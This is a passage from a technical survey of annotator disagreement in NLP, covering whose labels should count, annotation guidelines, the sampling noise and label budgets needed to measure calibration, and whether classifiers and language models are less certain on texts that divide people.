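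Having so few labels also makes the 26% hard to interpret, because chance alone could produce it. Suppose that men and women were equally likely to call each reply ironic, and that this likelihood varied between replies enough to match how often EPIC's annotators were unanimous. Three labels from each group would then give opposite majorities on about 26% of the replies. With two or three labels per group, the figure would be between about 15% and 36%, depending on how the researchers treat ties.

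Frenda and colleagues' analysis suggests that gender may not be the most informative division in these data. Men and women agreed with the majority label about equally (average Cohen's kappa of 0.47 for men and 0.48 for women). The averages were 0.41 for Asian annotators and 0.49 for White annotators, a significant difference, though one of several that the researchers examined. *MultiPICo* (2024), which covers irony in several languages, also reports that demographic groups may disagree significantly. The experiment by Bisharat and colleagues shows that predicting the distribution helps both men and women, but testing how much calibration suffers when groups share one forecast would require groups that clearly differ and more labels from each.

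### Whose judgments should count

No forecast suits both groups, so someone has to decide how much weight each group gets. For the comment that divides A and B, the target is 0.45 in a population that is 30% A, 0.30 if only B's judgment counts, and 0.55 if the groups have equal weight. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three reasons for a developer to follow annotators' judgments. Annotators may stand in for the developer, provide evidence about a fact or about public opinion, or have authority as representatives of the public. Coyne discusses human feedback for training chatbots, but the same reasons apply to toxicity labels.

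A representative sample suits questions about what a community thinks, because the developer wants to know the distribution of views and people need no expertise to report their own. Coyne adds that a randomly chosen group can have some authority, like a small legislature, if the developer agrees to follow its decisions. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, argue for sampling from a product's users when those users need to agree with the product's decisions.

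The main difficulty is recruiting enough annotators. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) estimate in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* that a representative distribution of labels takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators per item. They cite a study with 641 annotators that covered only 15 texts. Developers also have to know who their users are, and Kraus and Kroll warn that crowdwork sites do not yet represent national populations. Quality checks can also undo careful sampling. If developers remove annotators who disagree with the developers' answers, the remaining labels no longer show what the community thinks.

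In a representative sample, other annotators can also outvote the people a comment attacks. If those people make up 5% of annotators, and all of them call the comment toxic along with 20% of everyone else, only 24% of the pooled annotators call it toxic. Fleisig and colleagues give priority to the judgment of the people attacked because they bear the harm. But to find them, a developer has to ask annotators about characteristics such as sexual orientation, and disclosing these can expose annotators to discrimination. Who counts as affected is also debatable, because removing a comment affects its author too. Bisharat and colleagues note that overrating severity suppresses legitimate speech and underrating it leaves victims unprotected.

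Experts have a better claim when the answer depends on knowledge. Fleisig and colleagues cite a study of gang-related tweets in which people familiar with the community's language made better-informed judgments than other annotators. But whether a platform should allow a phrase is a question of values, and knowing what the phrase means does not by itself give experts the authority to decide it. Experts can also disagree, as the dermatologists did in the study by Stutz and colleagues, so choosing them does not remove the need for a label distribution.

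Gordon and colleagues' jury method lets a developer choose the mix of annotators directly. Their best argument is that no classifier can satisfy everyone, so developers should make the choice openly. Every pool of annotators already gives some groups more weight than others, even if nobody planned it. But the method also gives power to whoever selects the jury. Fleisig and colleagues warn that selectors may favour people who confirm their own views. In the example of A and B, cutting A's seats from 60% to 30% reverses the majority. Coyne describes a related danger, in which a company presents a decision as the public's while keeping control of it, and so appears less responsible for any harm. Fixing the jury's makeup before seeing any verdicts would reduce both problems.

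### Asking for opinions or applying written rules

A developer can instead write rules and require all annotators to apply them. Röttger and colleagues call this prescriptive annotation, as opposed to descriptive annotation, which asks annotators for their own opinions. They recommend choosing one deliberately, because a dataset that mixes the two doesn't capture a range of opinions or follow one standard consistently. A researcher studying views of hate speech needs opinions, for example, while a company enforcing a content policy needs labels that follow the policy.

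To show the difference, they randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The table includes Fleiss' kappa, a counterpart of Cohen's kappa for more than two annotators.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Give your own opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
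| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

With detailed guidelines, the rate at which two annotators disagreed fell from about 26% to 6%. When disagreement is this low, groups of annotators cannot differ much on most posts, so one prediction can suit nearly everyone who applies the guidelines. Because the guidelines are written down, outsiders can also read and challenge them.

The short definition did not improve agreement, which casts doubt on Bisharat and colleagues' conclusion that the disagreement in their Instagram data reflects the subjectivity of the task and not vague instructions. They base this on the workers having a written rubric, but that rubric gave each level of severity only a brief definition and one example. More detailed guidelines might have removed much of the disagreement.

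The main drawback of rules is that somebody has to decide which view they express, and may ignore minority views. High agreement does not show that the rules are sensible. Kraus and Kroll describe a study of television violence in which coders agreed closely, but the scheme put a funny home video programme in the same category as a violent crime drama. Rules also leave gaps that annotators fill with their own judgment. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that annotators usually don't record which guideline they applied, which makes it harder to trace a doubtful label to the rule behind it.

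Annotators' answers also depend on whether they judge a violation or only report facts. For *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) invented rules for office clothing, school meals, dogs in apartments and online comments. Some participants saw a rule and judged whether each item broke it. Others only reported whether the item had the features the rule prohibited, such as high sugar content, and the researchers then applied the rule to their answers. Twenty participants labelled each item in each condition.

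The people who judged violations directly found fewer of them. The average difference was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and between 15 and 20 for meals and dogs. Telling the other participants what setting the items were for did not eliminate the difference. Models trained on the reported features predicted too many violations in all four cases. A model can therefore be calibrated to whether people see a prohibited feature and still overestimate how often they would say an item breaks the rule.

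A case study by Kraus and Kroll may have this problem. They had to choose between two filters for a company's chatbot, so they asked 80 people who resembled its users about 50 questions that only the stricter filter blocked. Participants judged that most of these questions called for a subjective or value-based answer, and Kraus and Kroll chose the stricter filter. But they did not ask whether the chatbot should refuse the questions, and the results from Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that fewer people would have said it should.

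Coyne recommends that developers separate the qualities annotators judge and choose people for each. Experts could check whether a medical claim is true, while a representative sample judges whether its wording is offensive. Developers can also combine representation with written rules. In a method called Collective Constitutional AI, a representative group chooses written principles and a language model applies them. People argue about the principles once instead of voting on every comment, though the majority can still outvote a minority when the group chooses them.

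## How many labels and annotators a calibration measurement needs

An item's label distribution is an estimate based on however many annotators the project could afford. If 60% of a large population would call a comment toxic, the chance that exactly three of five randomly chosen people will do so is only about 35%. A model that gives the comment a probability of 0.6 therefore looks wrong in most samples of five, even though it is right. An evaluator needs to know how much of the measured error comes from the model and how much from the small number of labels.

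### The sampling-noise floor

Let p_c be the share of the population who would choose label c, and x_c the share among n annotators who label the item independently. Whether one annotator chooses label c has variance p_c(1 − p_c), and averaging n annotators divides that variance by n. A forecast that equals the population shares exactly still has an expected squared error of

(1/n) Σ_c p_c(1 − p_c)

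This is the sampling-noise floor. For a comment that divides people 60 to 40, the sum is 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.48, so the floor is 0.48 with one label, 0.096 with five and 0.0048 with 100. Any other forecast f has its own error on top:

expected squared error = Σ_c (f_c − p_c)² + (1/n) Σ_c p_c(1 − p_c)

A forecast of 0.7 for the same comment has a true squared error of 0.02. With five labels, the expected measured error is 0.116, and more than four fifths of that is noise. With 100 labels, it is 0.0248, and about a fifth is noise.

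The floor is the same for every model scored on the same items and labels, so it doesn't favour one model over another. But it makes improvements look proportionally smaller. Halving the true squared error from 0.02 to 0.01 lowers the five-label score only from 0.116 to 0.106. For this reason, Bisharat and colleagues measured progress towards their simulated floor of 0.069 instead of towards zero. The floor also makes it hard to compare scores across datasets with different numbers of labels per item.

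### Why distribution error misleads when labels are few

Baan and colleagues describe their distribution error, the total variation distance, as a proper scoring rule. One label per item is enough to test this. If the observed label is c, the distance is 1 − f_c, so its expected value is

1 − Σ_c p_c f_c

For the 60/40 comment and a forecast q for "toxic", this equals 0.6 − 0.2q, which keeps falling as q rises.

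| Forecast for "toxic" | Expected distribution error | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

A forecaster who knows that the share is 0.6 would minimize the expected distribution error by reporting 1.0, so distribution error is not proper in the sense that Gneiting and Raftery defined. It does have the weaker property that only the correct forecast would score zero against the exact population shares.

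The problem shrinks as more annotators label each item. With two possible labels, the forecast with the lowest expected distribution error is the median of the shares that n annotators might produce. If a label's true share is 0.9, all five annotators choose that label 59% of the time, so the median is 1 and a forecast of 1 has a lower expected error than the correct forecast of 0.9. The same happens whenever pⁿ is above one half, where p is the label's true share. The two middle columns of the table give the expected errors of a perfect forecast for the 60/40 comment.

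| Labels per item | Squared error | Distribution error | True share above which a forecast of 1 has the lowest distribution error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.096 | 0.166 | 0.87 |
| 20 | 0.024 | 0.086 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 0.0048 | 0.039 | 0.99 |

ChaosNLI has 100 labels per item, so the best forecast for a two-label item is always within 0.01 of the true share. The mistaken claim therefore has little effect on Baan and colleagues' results, but the same measure would be much less reliable with five labels per item.

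An evaluator can't simply subtract the noise from a distribution error, as they can with squared error. With five labels, a forecast of 0.8 for the 60/40 comment has an expected distribution error of 0.23. Subtracting the perfect forecast's expected error of 0.17 would leave less than 0.07, but the true distance is 0.2.

In the Instagram data, each comment has three to five severity labels. When Bisharat and colleagues fitted Dirichlet calibration to label distributions instead of majority labels, the Brier score fell by 12%, but total variation distance fell only from 0.237 to 0.233. With so few labels, some of the overconfidence that majority labels encourage lowers total variation distance, which may explain part of the discrepancy. The Brier score also penalises large errors more heavily, so we can't tell from the published averages how much each effect contributes.

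### Corrections that use pairs of labels

The floor depends on the population shares, which nobody knows, but an evaluator can estimate it from the labels themselves. Mimori, Sasada and colleagues (2020), in *Diagnostic Uncertainty Calibration*, derived a correction for squared error. The bias comes from squaring an estimated share, because chance variation makes x² larger than p² on average. But p² is also the probability that two different annotators both choose the label. If three of five annotators say "toxic", they form ten pairs, and in three of those pairs both people said "toxic". The pairs give an estimate of 0.30 for p², where squaring the share gives 0.36. Making this replacement for every label yields

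corrected error = Σ_c (f_c − x_c)² − Σ_c x_c(1 − x_c) / (n − 1)

The table applies the formula to a perfect forecast of 0.6 and five annotators.

| Annotators who say "toxic" | Chance | Squared error | Correction | Corrected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.72 | 0.00 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 7.7% | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 23.0% | 0.08 | 0.12 | −0.04 |
| 3 | 34.6% | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.12 |
| 4 | 25.9% | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
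| 5 | 7.8% | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.32 |
| Average | | 0.096 | 0.096 | 0.00 |

The correction can give a single comment a negative squared error, which makes no sense, so it is useful only for averages over many comments. It also needs at least two labels per comment, because the formula divides by n − 1. With one label per comment, a forecast of 0.6 for every comment looks equally good whether people split 60 to 40 on each comment or everyone agrees on which 60% of the comments are toxic.

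Mimori and colleagues tested the correction on simulated items whose true shares were spread evenly between 0 and 1. For a perfect forecaster, the uncorrected squared error should average about 0.17 with two labels per item and 0.07 with five, regardless of the number of items. The corrected estimates were close to zero, even with two labels.

They then applied it to more than 90,000 images of blood cells. Medical technologists had sorted the images into 22 types, with an average of 5.67 technologists labeling each image. The corrected error was 0.0435 for the original network and 0.0430 after temperature scaling. It fell to 0.0378 when the network averaged its predictions over altered copies of each image. Subtracting the noise made such differences easier to see, because the noise had added to every model's score.

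Label noise can make binned measures overstate calibration error. Take a bin of 50 comments that each divide people 60 to 40, with one label per comment. The share of "toxic" labels in the bin has a standard error of 0.069, so even a perfectly calibrated model would show an average gap of about 0.055 between its predictions and that share. ECE uses the absolute size of each gap, so positive and negative errors in different bins don't cancel. Mimori and colleagues correct for this by squaring the gap, then subtracting the variance of the items' label shares after dividing that variance by one less than the number of items in the bin. Their version works with one label per item because it compares pairs of different items in the same bin.

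### When the same few people label everything

Both corrections treat annotators as interchangeable. Suppose instead that some are stricter than others, and that the share of comments a person calls toxic has a standard deviation of 0.10 between people. If five people label the whole dataset, the average of their shares has a standard error of 0.10 / √5 ≈ 0.045 from differences in strictness. Adding comments cannot reduce this error, because the same five people label the new ones.

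If the population share is 0.6 for every comment, J annotators give L labels in total, and each annotator labels equally many comments, the standard error of the average label share is

√(0.01 / J + 0.23 / L)

where 0.01 is the variance in strictness and 0.23 is the rest of a single label's variance of 0.24.

| Annotators | Labels per annotator | Total labels | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 1,000 | 0.047 |
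| 5 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 0.045 |
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 0.021 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.015 |

Collecting ten times as many labels from the same five people barely reduces the error, while spreading the original 1,000 labels over 50 people more than halves it. With five people, the average label share will be off by more than 0.09 about one time in twenty. If the five people are strict about everything, a perfectly calibrated model will appear to predict too low in every bin.

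The corrections from the last section do not solve this problem. The binned version compares different comments, but if the same five people labelled them all, their shared strictness looks like a calibration error and adds an average of 0.002 to the squared gap, however many comments there are. The item-level version compares different people, so it is right on average over all the panels a project might have recruited. But the project has only one panel, and adding comments does not remove that panel's error. To estimate this uncertainty, an evaluator needs to know which labels came from the same person.

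### More items or more annotators per item

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, asked how to divide a fixed number of labels between items and annotators. They simulated comparing two models, using label distributions fitted to data on toxicity, chatbot safety, offensiveness and tweets about jobs. For each item, the simulated annotators and model A drew labels from the same distribution. Model B drew from a mixture, with 70% weight on that distribution and 30% on a random one. Pandita and colleagues then looked for the smallest number of labels at which a statistical test could detect that model B was worse. The table shows their results for total variation distance and for accuracy, which compares the annotators' most common label with the model's.

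| Data | Accuracy: total labels | Accuracy: labels per item | Total variation: total labels | Total variation: labels per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| DICES (chatbot safety) | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| D3code (offensiveness) | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Jobs, question 1 | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Jobs, question 3 | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026), two members of the team, turn these results into advice for benchmark builders. They say that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few and that reliable results often require more than ten. They recommend adding items to measure agreement with the majority and adding raters to capture the range of opinion. With the right balance, they say, about 1,000 labels in total can be enough.

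That total is not a safe default. In an earlier simulation with seven datasets, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that the smallest sufficient total ranged from 200 to 10,000 labels, even with mean absolute error as the only metric. The best number of labels per item ranged from 1 to 100.

Following the advice to use many raters per item also means testing very few items. A budget of 1,000 labels with 120 per item covers eight comments, and 250 labels with 240 per item cover a single tweet. These designs succeed in the simulation because model B has the same proportion of noise on every item. A real model might fail only on sarcasm or on one political topic, and a sample of eight comments could easily contain no such cases. In the same simulations, confidence intervals for total variation distance were narrowest with one to eight labels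 per item, at the budgets in the table.

Another difference from calibration is that the simulated models produce labels instead of probabilities. More labels per item therefore reduce noise in the models' output as well as in the annotators' answers, whereas a classifier that reports probabilities has no such output noise. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and did not test their recommendations on newly collected labels.

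For models that report probabilities, the Brier score leads to different advice. If two models forecast f and g for "toxic" and a share x of annotators choose it, the difference between their scores on that comment is

2(f − x)² − 2(g − x)² = 2(f − g)(f + g − 2x)

The squared terms in x cancel, so noise in x does not bias the comparison. Spreading a fixed number of labels over more comments reduces the annotators' noise at least as much as putting several labels on each comment, and it also reduces the error from the choice of comments. One label on each of 1,000 comments therefore compares two models at least as precisely as ten labels on each of 100. This assumes that annotators are interchangeable and ignores the cost of finding and preparing extra comments.

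When annotators are not interchangeable, all these budgets are too small. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) repeated the simulations by resampling real labels and tracking who gave each one. In the part of DICES it used, the same 123 raters judged all 350 conversations. One analysis drew new raters for each conversation, and the other drew one panel and used it for every conversation. In the toxicity data, the same people had labelled all 20 comments in a batch, so the second analysis drew a panel for each batch. The table gives the smallest total number of labels needed to detect a model with a fifth of its answers randomly changed.

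| Data | Measure | Raters drawn afresh for each item | Raters shared across items |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICES | Accuracy | 25,000 | Not detected with 50,000 |
| DICES | Mean absolute error | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| Toxicity | Accuracy | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Toxicity | Mean absolute error | 1,000 | 2,500 |

For a model with 30% of its answers changed, sharing raters also raised the best number of raters per item for mean absolute error, from 40 to 100 on DICES and from 9 to 20 on the toxicity data. These figures are rough because Pandita and colleagues tried only nine budgets, each at least roughly double the last. The toxicity comments also have only five raters each, so a simulated panel of 20 contains the same people several times.

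Pandita and colleagues also repeated the analysis with only five of the DICES raters, treating their ratings as the whole dataset. The results then resembled those for the toxicity data, and they suggest the small number of raters in both may explain this. If so, a pilot study with five annotators is a poor guide to how many a project needs, because resampling five people cannot show how much a sixth would differ from them.

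### Fitting a correction and judging predictions

Fitting a calibration map takes far fewer labels per item than judging individual predictions. One label per item was enough for Tao and colleagues and for Bisharat and colleagues, but the labels should still come from many people. If five annotators supply them all, a flexible map such as Dirichlet calibration can learn those five people's average strictness and apply it to every future prediction.

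Checking the forecast for a single comment takes many labels on that comment. If the population splits 60/40 on it, the 95% margin of error on the observed share is about 0.43 with five labels, 0.21 with 20 and 0.10 with 100. Reducing the margin to 0.05 would take about 370 labels. Even ChaosNLI, with 100 labels per item, has too few to determine reliably whether a forecast of 0.6 or 0.65 is closer to the population share for one item. Two labels per item are enough to estimate the average squared error across items, if the evaluator uses the pair-based correction.

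An evaluator also needs at least two labels from a group on each comment scored to estimate how well forecasts match that group's label distributions comment by comment. If the group makes up 20% of the pool and each comment goes to five random annotators, only 26% of comments will have at least two labels from the group. With ten annotators, 62% will. Recruiting two people from each group for every comment ensures that all comments have enough labels, and it requires fewer labels when there are only two or three groups.

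One label per comment can show that a group uses "toxic" more often than the model predicts on average, provided enough members of the group take part. If strictness has a standard deviation of 0.10 among the people in each of two groups, estimating the difference between the groups' averages with a standard error of 0.02 requires at least 50 people from each group, no matter how many comments each person labels.

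## Whether models are uncertain where people disagree

Suppose a model gives each of two comments a 0.5 probability of being toxic. The first uses a slang word that never appeared in the training data, although every annotator knows whether it is an insult or a compliment. The second is a joke that half of the annotators find toxic. The 0.5 reflects the model's lack of knowledge in the first case and disagreement among people in the second.

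In *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities*, Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024) point out that researchers interpret a model's predicted probability in two ways. Some treat it as the chance that the model's answer is correct, others as the share of people who would give that answer. Common explanations of calibration fit both readings. For example, events with a predicted probability of 70% should occur 70% of the time, but an "event" can be either a correct prediction or an annotator's choice of a label.

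One number cannot convey the difference. If the slang word is as likely to be an insult as a compliment, given what the model has learned, then 0.5 is the best forecast of a randomly chosen annotator's label for both comments. A forecast about two annotators would differ, because two people always agree on the slang comment and agree on the joke only half the time. Let p be the share of people who would say "toxic", and let E and Var be the mean and variance over the values of p that the model's information allows. Then

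P(both say "toxic") = E[p²] = (E[p])² + Var(p)

The forecast for one annotator is E[p], which is 0.5 for both comments. For the slang comment, p is either 0 or 1, so its variance is 0.25 and two annotators would both say "toxic" with probability 0.5. For the joke, p is known to be 0.5, so its variance is zero and that probability is 0.25. A model would have to report the variance of p as well as its mean for a moderator to tell the two comments apart. The moderator could settle the slang comment by asking one more person, but not the joke.

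### Reporting doubt and disagreement separately

Baan and colleagues recommend using the predicted probabilities to represent the label distribution and a separate signal to indicate whether to trust the prediction. Ordinary training doesn't supply that signal, because it produces a single network and no record of the other networks that would have fitted the data about as well.

One remedy they list is to train several networks, known as an ensemble. Suppose four networks give the slang comment 0.95, 0.95, 0.05 and 0.05, and all four give the joke 0.5. Both averages are 0.5, but the networks disagree only on the slang comment, which shows that the training data didn't cover it. This works only if the networks learned from label distributions. Networks trained on majority labels would tend to give nearly 1 to a comment that 60% of people call toxic, and their agreement would hide the disagreement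 among people. Networks trained on the same data can also agree on a comment that the data didn't cover. If all four give the slang comment 0.5, their outputs don't distinguish it from the joke.

Another remedy is a separate model that predicts errors. *Predicting Disagreement with Human Raters in LLM-as-a-Judge Difficulty Assessment* (Ehara, 2026) presents one for language models that rate how difficult English sentences are for learners. It places the sentences in the embedding space of a second model, checks whether the ratings are consistent with the sentences' positions there, and flags ratings that human raters are likely to dispute. For two large open models, it identified these ratings better than methods based on the models' own probabilities. Such a tool predicts when a model will differ from people, which is the first kind of uncertainty, but not when people will differ from each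 other.

### Abstaining on items that divide people

A model can also abstain, usually when its highest probability is below a threshold. In *CROWD-CALIBRATOR*, Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues (2024) instead estimated how annotators would label each item and had the classifier abstain when its probabilities were far from that estimate.

Their classifier, RoBERTa, was trained on majority labels. For natural language inference, they trained a small network on ChaosNLI to predict the label distribution. No hate speech dataset had enough labels per comment for this, so they trained a separate small network for each of 24 annotators who had labelled more than 2,000 items, and pooled the predictions. The best versions also added the entropy of the classifier's probabilities to the distance. Without the entropy, a classifier that gives 0.5 to an evenly disputed comment has a distance of zero,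 so it still answers.

The table shows accuracy on the answered items, averaged as the share of items answered varies from none to all. For the new method, it shows the best version reported for each dataset.

| Test data | Confidence threshold | Distance from estimated annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, same sources as training | 0.930 | 0.929 |
| Hate speech, Davidson | 0.698 | 0.720 |
| Hate speech, Founta | 0.770 | 0.791 |
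| Hate speech, HateCheck | 0.570 | 0.726 |
| Inference, ChaosNLI | 0.811 | 0.858 |
| Inference, ANLI | 0.281 | 0.335 |
| Inference, WANLI | 0.726 | 0.735 |

On ChaosNLI, the model could answer 36% of the items at 90% accuracy with the new rule, compared with 8% with the confidence threshold. But the test set had only 312 items, and the new method was trained on ChaosNLI labels that the threshold method did not use. Khurana and colleagues also looked at the results when choosing which annotators to use for each unseen hate speech dataset, which probably inflates the gains on those datasets. On ANLI, even the better figure is no higher than random guessing among three labels would give.

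The method also combines the two kinds of uncertainty into one score. If the classifier gives "toxic" a probability of 0.5 and every annotator would say "toxic", the total variation distance is 0.5. If the classifier gives it 0.95 and annotators would split evenly, the distance is 0.45. The system may abstain in both cases, and the user does not learn why. Because the researchers measured accuracy, their results don't show whether the system abstained mainly on items that people dispute.

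They had first tried training RoBERTa on soft labels from the hate speech data, but it remained confident on many disputed comments. This may be partly because they made the labels by applying the softmax function to the votes, as there were so few per comment, instead of using each label's share of them. If the inputs are vote counts, a two-to-one split gives the leading label a probability of 0.73, and so does a single vote. The model would then have had the same target for a disputed comment as for one that only one person had labelled.

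### Language models on disputed texts

Three studies from 2026 measured directly whether language models are less certain about texts that divide people. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (April 2026), Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues took 2,000 Reddit comments from GoEmotions, each labelled by three to five people. They asked four language models 40 times per comment which of 28 categories applied, and used the share of answers in each category as each model's distribution. For comparison, they used a RoBERTa classifier trained on GoEmotions. They correlated the entropy of each model's distribution with the entropy of the human labels.

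In September, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*. Five annotators had rated the politeness of each of 498 requests on a scale from 1 to 25. Five language models chose a politeness label and gave their confidence from 0 to 100. A sixth model, Jev, is a "decision model" that returns a confidence score and a probability for each label instead of text. The researchers correlated the models' confidence with the standard deviation of the five human scores.

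*In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, November 2026) uses 225 items from SNLI. Five people judged whether a sentence followed from a caption, and then whether it followed from the photograph the caption described. Thirteen open models that accept images, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, answered the same questions. The researchers computed each model's entropy from the probabilities of the three answer letters and compared it with the entropy of the human labels and with the confidence the annotators reported.

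In the table, a positive correlation means that models were less certain where people disagreed more or, in the November study, felt less sure.

| Task and models | Source of the model's uncertainty | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Emotions, four language models | Repeated answers | 0.20 to 0.24 |
| Emotions, trained RoBERTa | Output probabilities | 0.47 |
| Politeness, six models | Reported confidence | −0.14 to −0.03 |
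| Captions, 13 models | Token probabilities | 0.24 (median) |
| Photographs, 13 models | Token probabilities | 0.15 (median) |

The correlations for politeness have the wrong sign, with Opus 5 tending to be slightly more confident about requests on which the human scores varied more. Yet across the 15 main tasks in the same study, Opus 5 had the lowest median ECE of the language models, at 0.066 against single reference labels. These results are compatible because the models' accuracy on politeness was unrelated to the spread of scores. If a model's confidence perfectly matched its chance of being correct, that confidence would therefore have almost no correlation with the spread. The politeness test is good evidence that even a strong model's confidence in an answer does not reveal human disagreement, but not that the confidence is badly calibrated.

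The spread of scores is also an imperfect measure of disagreement over labels, because two annotators who score a request 18 and 25 may both consider it polite.

Small numbers of annotators lower all these correlations. Suppose there are two labels, and the share of people who would choose the first is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across items. Even if a model knew every share, its uncertainty would have a correlation of only about 0.60 with the rate of disagreement among five annotators, and 0.45 with the rate among three. These ceilings don't apply exactly to 28 emotions or to rank correlations, but they suggest that RoBERTa's 0.47 may be closer to the best possible result than it looks. Correlations of 0.15 to 0.24 could still improve considerably.

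RoBERTa's lead over the language models may be overstated, however, because it may have been trained on many of the 2,000 comments used to compare them. Inoshita and colleagues appear to have drawn those comments from the whole of GoEmotions, and RoBERTa had trained on most of it.

In the November study, annotators' average confidence on a six-point scale was 5.4 for captions on which all five agreed and 4.7 for captions on which they split three to two. So people who disagree are often fairly sure of their own answers, as in the earlier example of two communities with settled views. A model that imitated one confident person would be confident on the split captions too.

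### Probabilities, repeated answers and stated percentages

How researchers obtain a language model's distribution affects what they can learn from it. For a one-word answer, the model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of one). Asking the question repeatedly at a sampling temperature of 1 gives a noisy estimate of the same probabilities. With ten answers and a probability of 0.5, the standard error is 0.16. Lower sampling temperatures make the most probable answer more frequent, as a low T does in temperature scaling. Repeated answers can add information if the model writes out its reasoning first, since it may reason differently each time.

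In the emotion study, raising the sampling temperature from 0 to 1 increased Qwen3-8B's correlation with human entropy from 0.11 to 0.21, while GPT-5.4-mini's stayed at about 0.21. At temperature 0, a model's repeated answers are nearly identical, but each answer could list several emotions. GPT-5.4-mini's uncertainty therefore seems to have come mostly from the number of emotions it listed in each answer, rather than from differences between answers.

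Users of commercial models often cannot see token probabilities. Ibrahim and Zaki found that none of the services for their 19 language models returned usable ones, so they asked the models for a percentage. Researchers can word such a request to ask about the model's own errors ("How confident are you in this answer?") or about human disagreement ("What percentage of people would choose each label?"). The politeness test used the first kind of question. Asking both would be a simple way to report the two quantities separately, although a language model can be wrong about either.

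*SHALA-LLM* (2026) describes a way to train language models to write a probability for each label, which a program then converts from text into numbers. Training samples several answers per item and reinforces those that receive more reward than the others. If the reward is a proper scoring rule applied to labels from randomly chosen annotators, the model receives the most reward on average by stating the true share of annotators who would choose each label.

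### Prompts with an annotator's past labels

Developers can ask a language model to predict each annotator's label and then pool the answers, instead of asking it for a distribution. In the 2025 Learning With Disagreements shared task, a research competition, teams predicted both the label distribution of each item and the labels of individual annotators. The four datasets covered sarcasm, irony, paraphrases and the VariErr sentence pairs. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) traces the series back to 2021, when the first edition introduced common tests for models that learn from disagreement.

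In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) describe the system that came second overall. They showed a language model ten items with an annotator's labels and asked it how that annotator would label a new one. The table compares GPT-4o, prompted with examples that matched the annotator's usual mix of labels, with a baseline that always predicts the most frequent label. Lower distances are better, but their scales differ, so they are comparable only within a row.

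| Dataset | Distance from label distribution: baseline | GPT-4o | Error for individuals: baseline | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 1.17 | 0.79 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Irony | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Paraphrases | 3.23 | 1.25 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| VariErr | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.25 |

The gain was largest for paraphrases, where the same four people rated every pair from −5 to 5. Past ratings show how someone uses such a scale. One annotator gave 0 to most pairs without a contradiction, and the models imitated this habit when predicting that annotator's ratings but did not predict 0 for two others who rarely used it. The gain was smallest for irony, where 506 annotators each answered yes or no. On that dataset, the two other language models did worse than the baseline, which Ignatev and colleagues attribute to the models' poor support for some of the dataset's nine languages. Adding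 annotators' explanations to the prompts lowered GPT-4o's distance to 1.12 for paraphrases and 0.38 for VariErr.

The models often predicted that everyone would agree on items that people disagreed on. In one example, a post about coins that had long gone out of use drew the reply "How old are you?", which most annotators considered ironic. The researchers suggest that the models' predictions may reflect common sense more than a range of views.

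Another explanation is the pooling method. The researchers set the sampling temperature to 0, so the model gave only the most probable label for each person. If each of five annotators has a 40% chance of calling a reply ironic, the most probable label for all five is "not ironic", and the pooled share is 0 instead of 0.4. The repeated-labelling experiments suggest that much disagreement comes from this kind of variation in each person's own labels, since people often contradict themselves. Asking the model for each person's probability and averaging the results would avoid the problem.

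### Prompts that describe an annotator

When an annotator's past labels are unavailable, a prompt can instead include a persona, which describes the person by traits such as gender, ethnicity and background. *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum* (Sarumi, Welch and colleagues, 2025) used personas with an older model, Llama 2 13B, and measured agreement between the simulated annotators with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance.

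| Dataset | Human annotators | Personas, temperature 0 | Personas, temperature 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets about Brexit | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| Abuse of chatbots | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

The simulated annotators agreed with each other much more than people did, except on the chatbot data at temperature 0.8. The lower agreement there comes from random sampling, which would also make a single persona's answers vary between runs, so it is not evidence that the personas captured different views.

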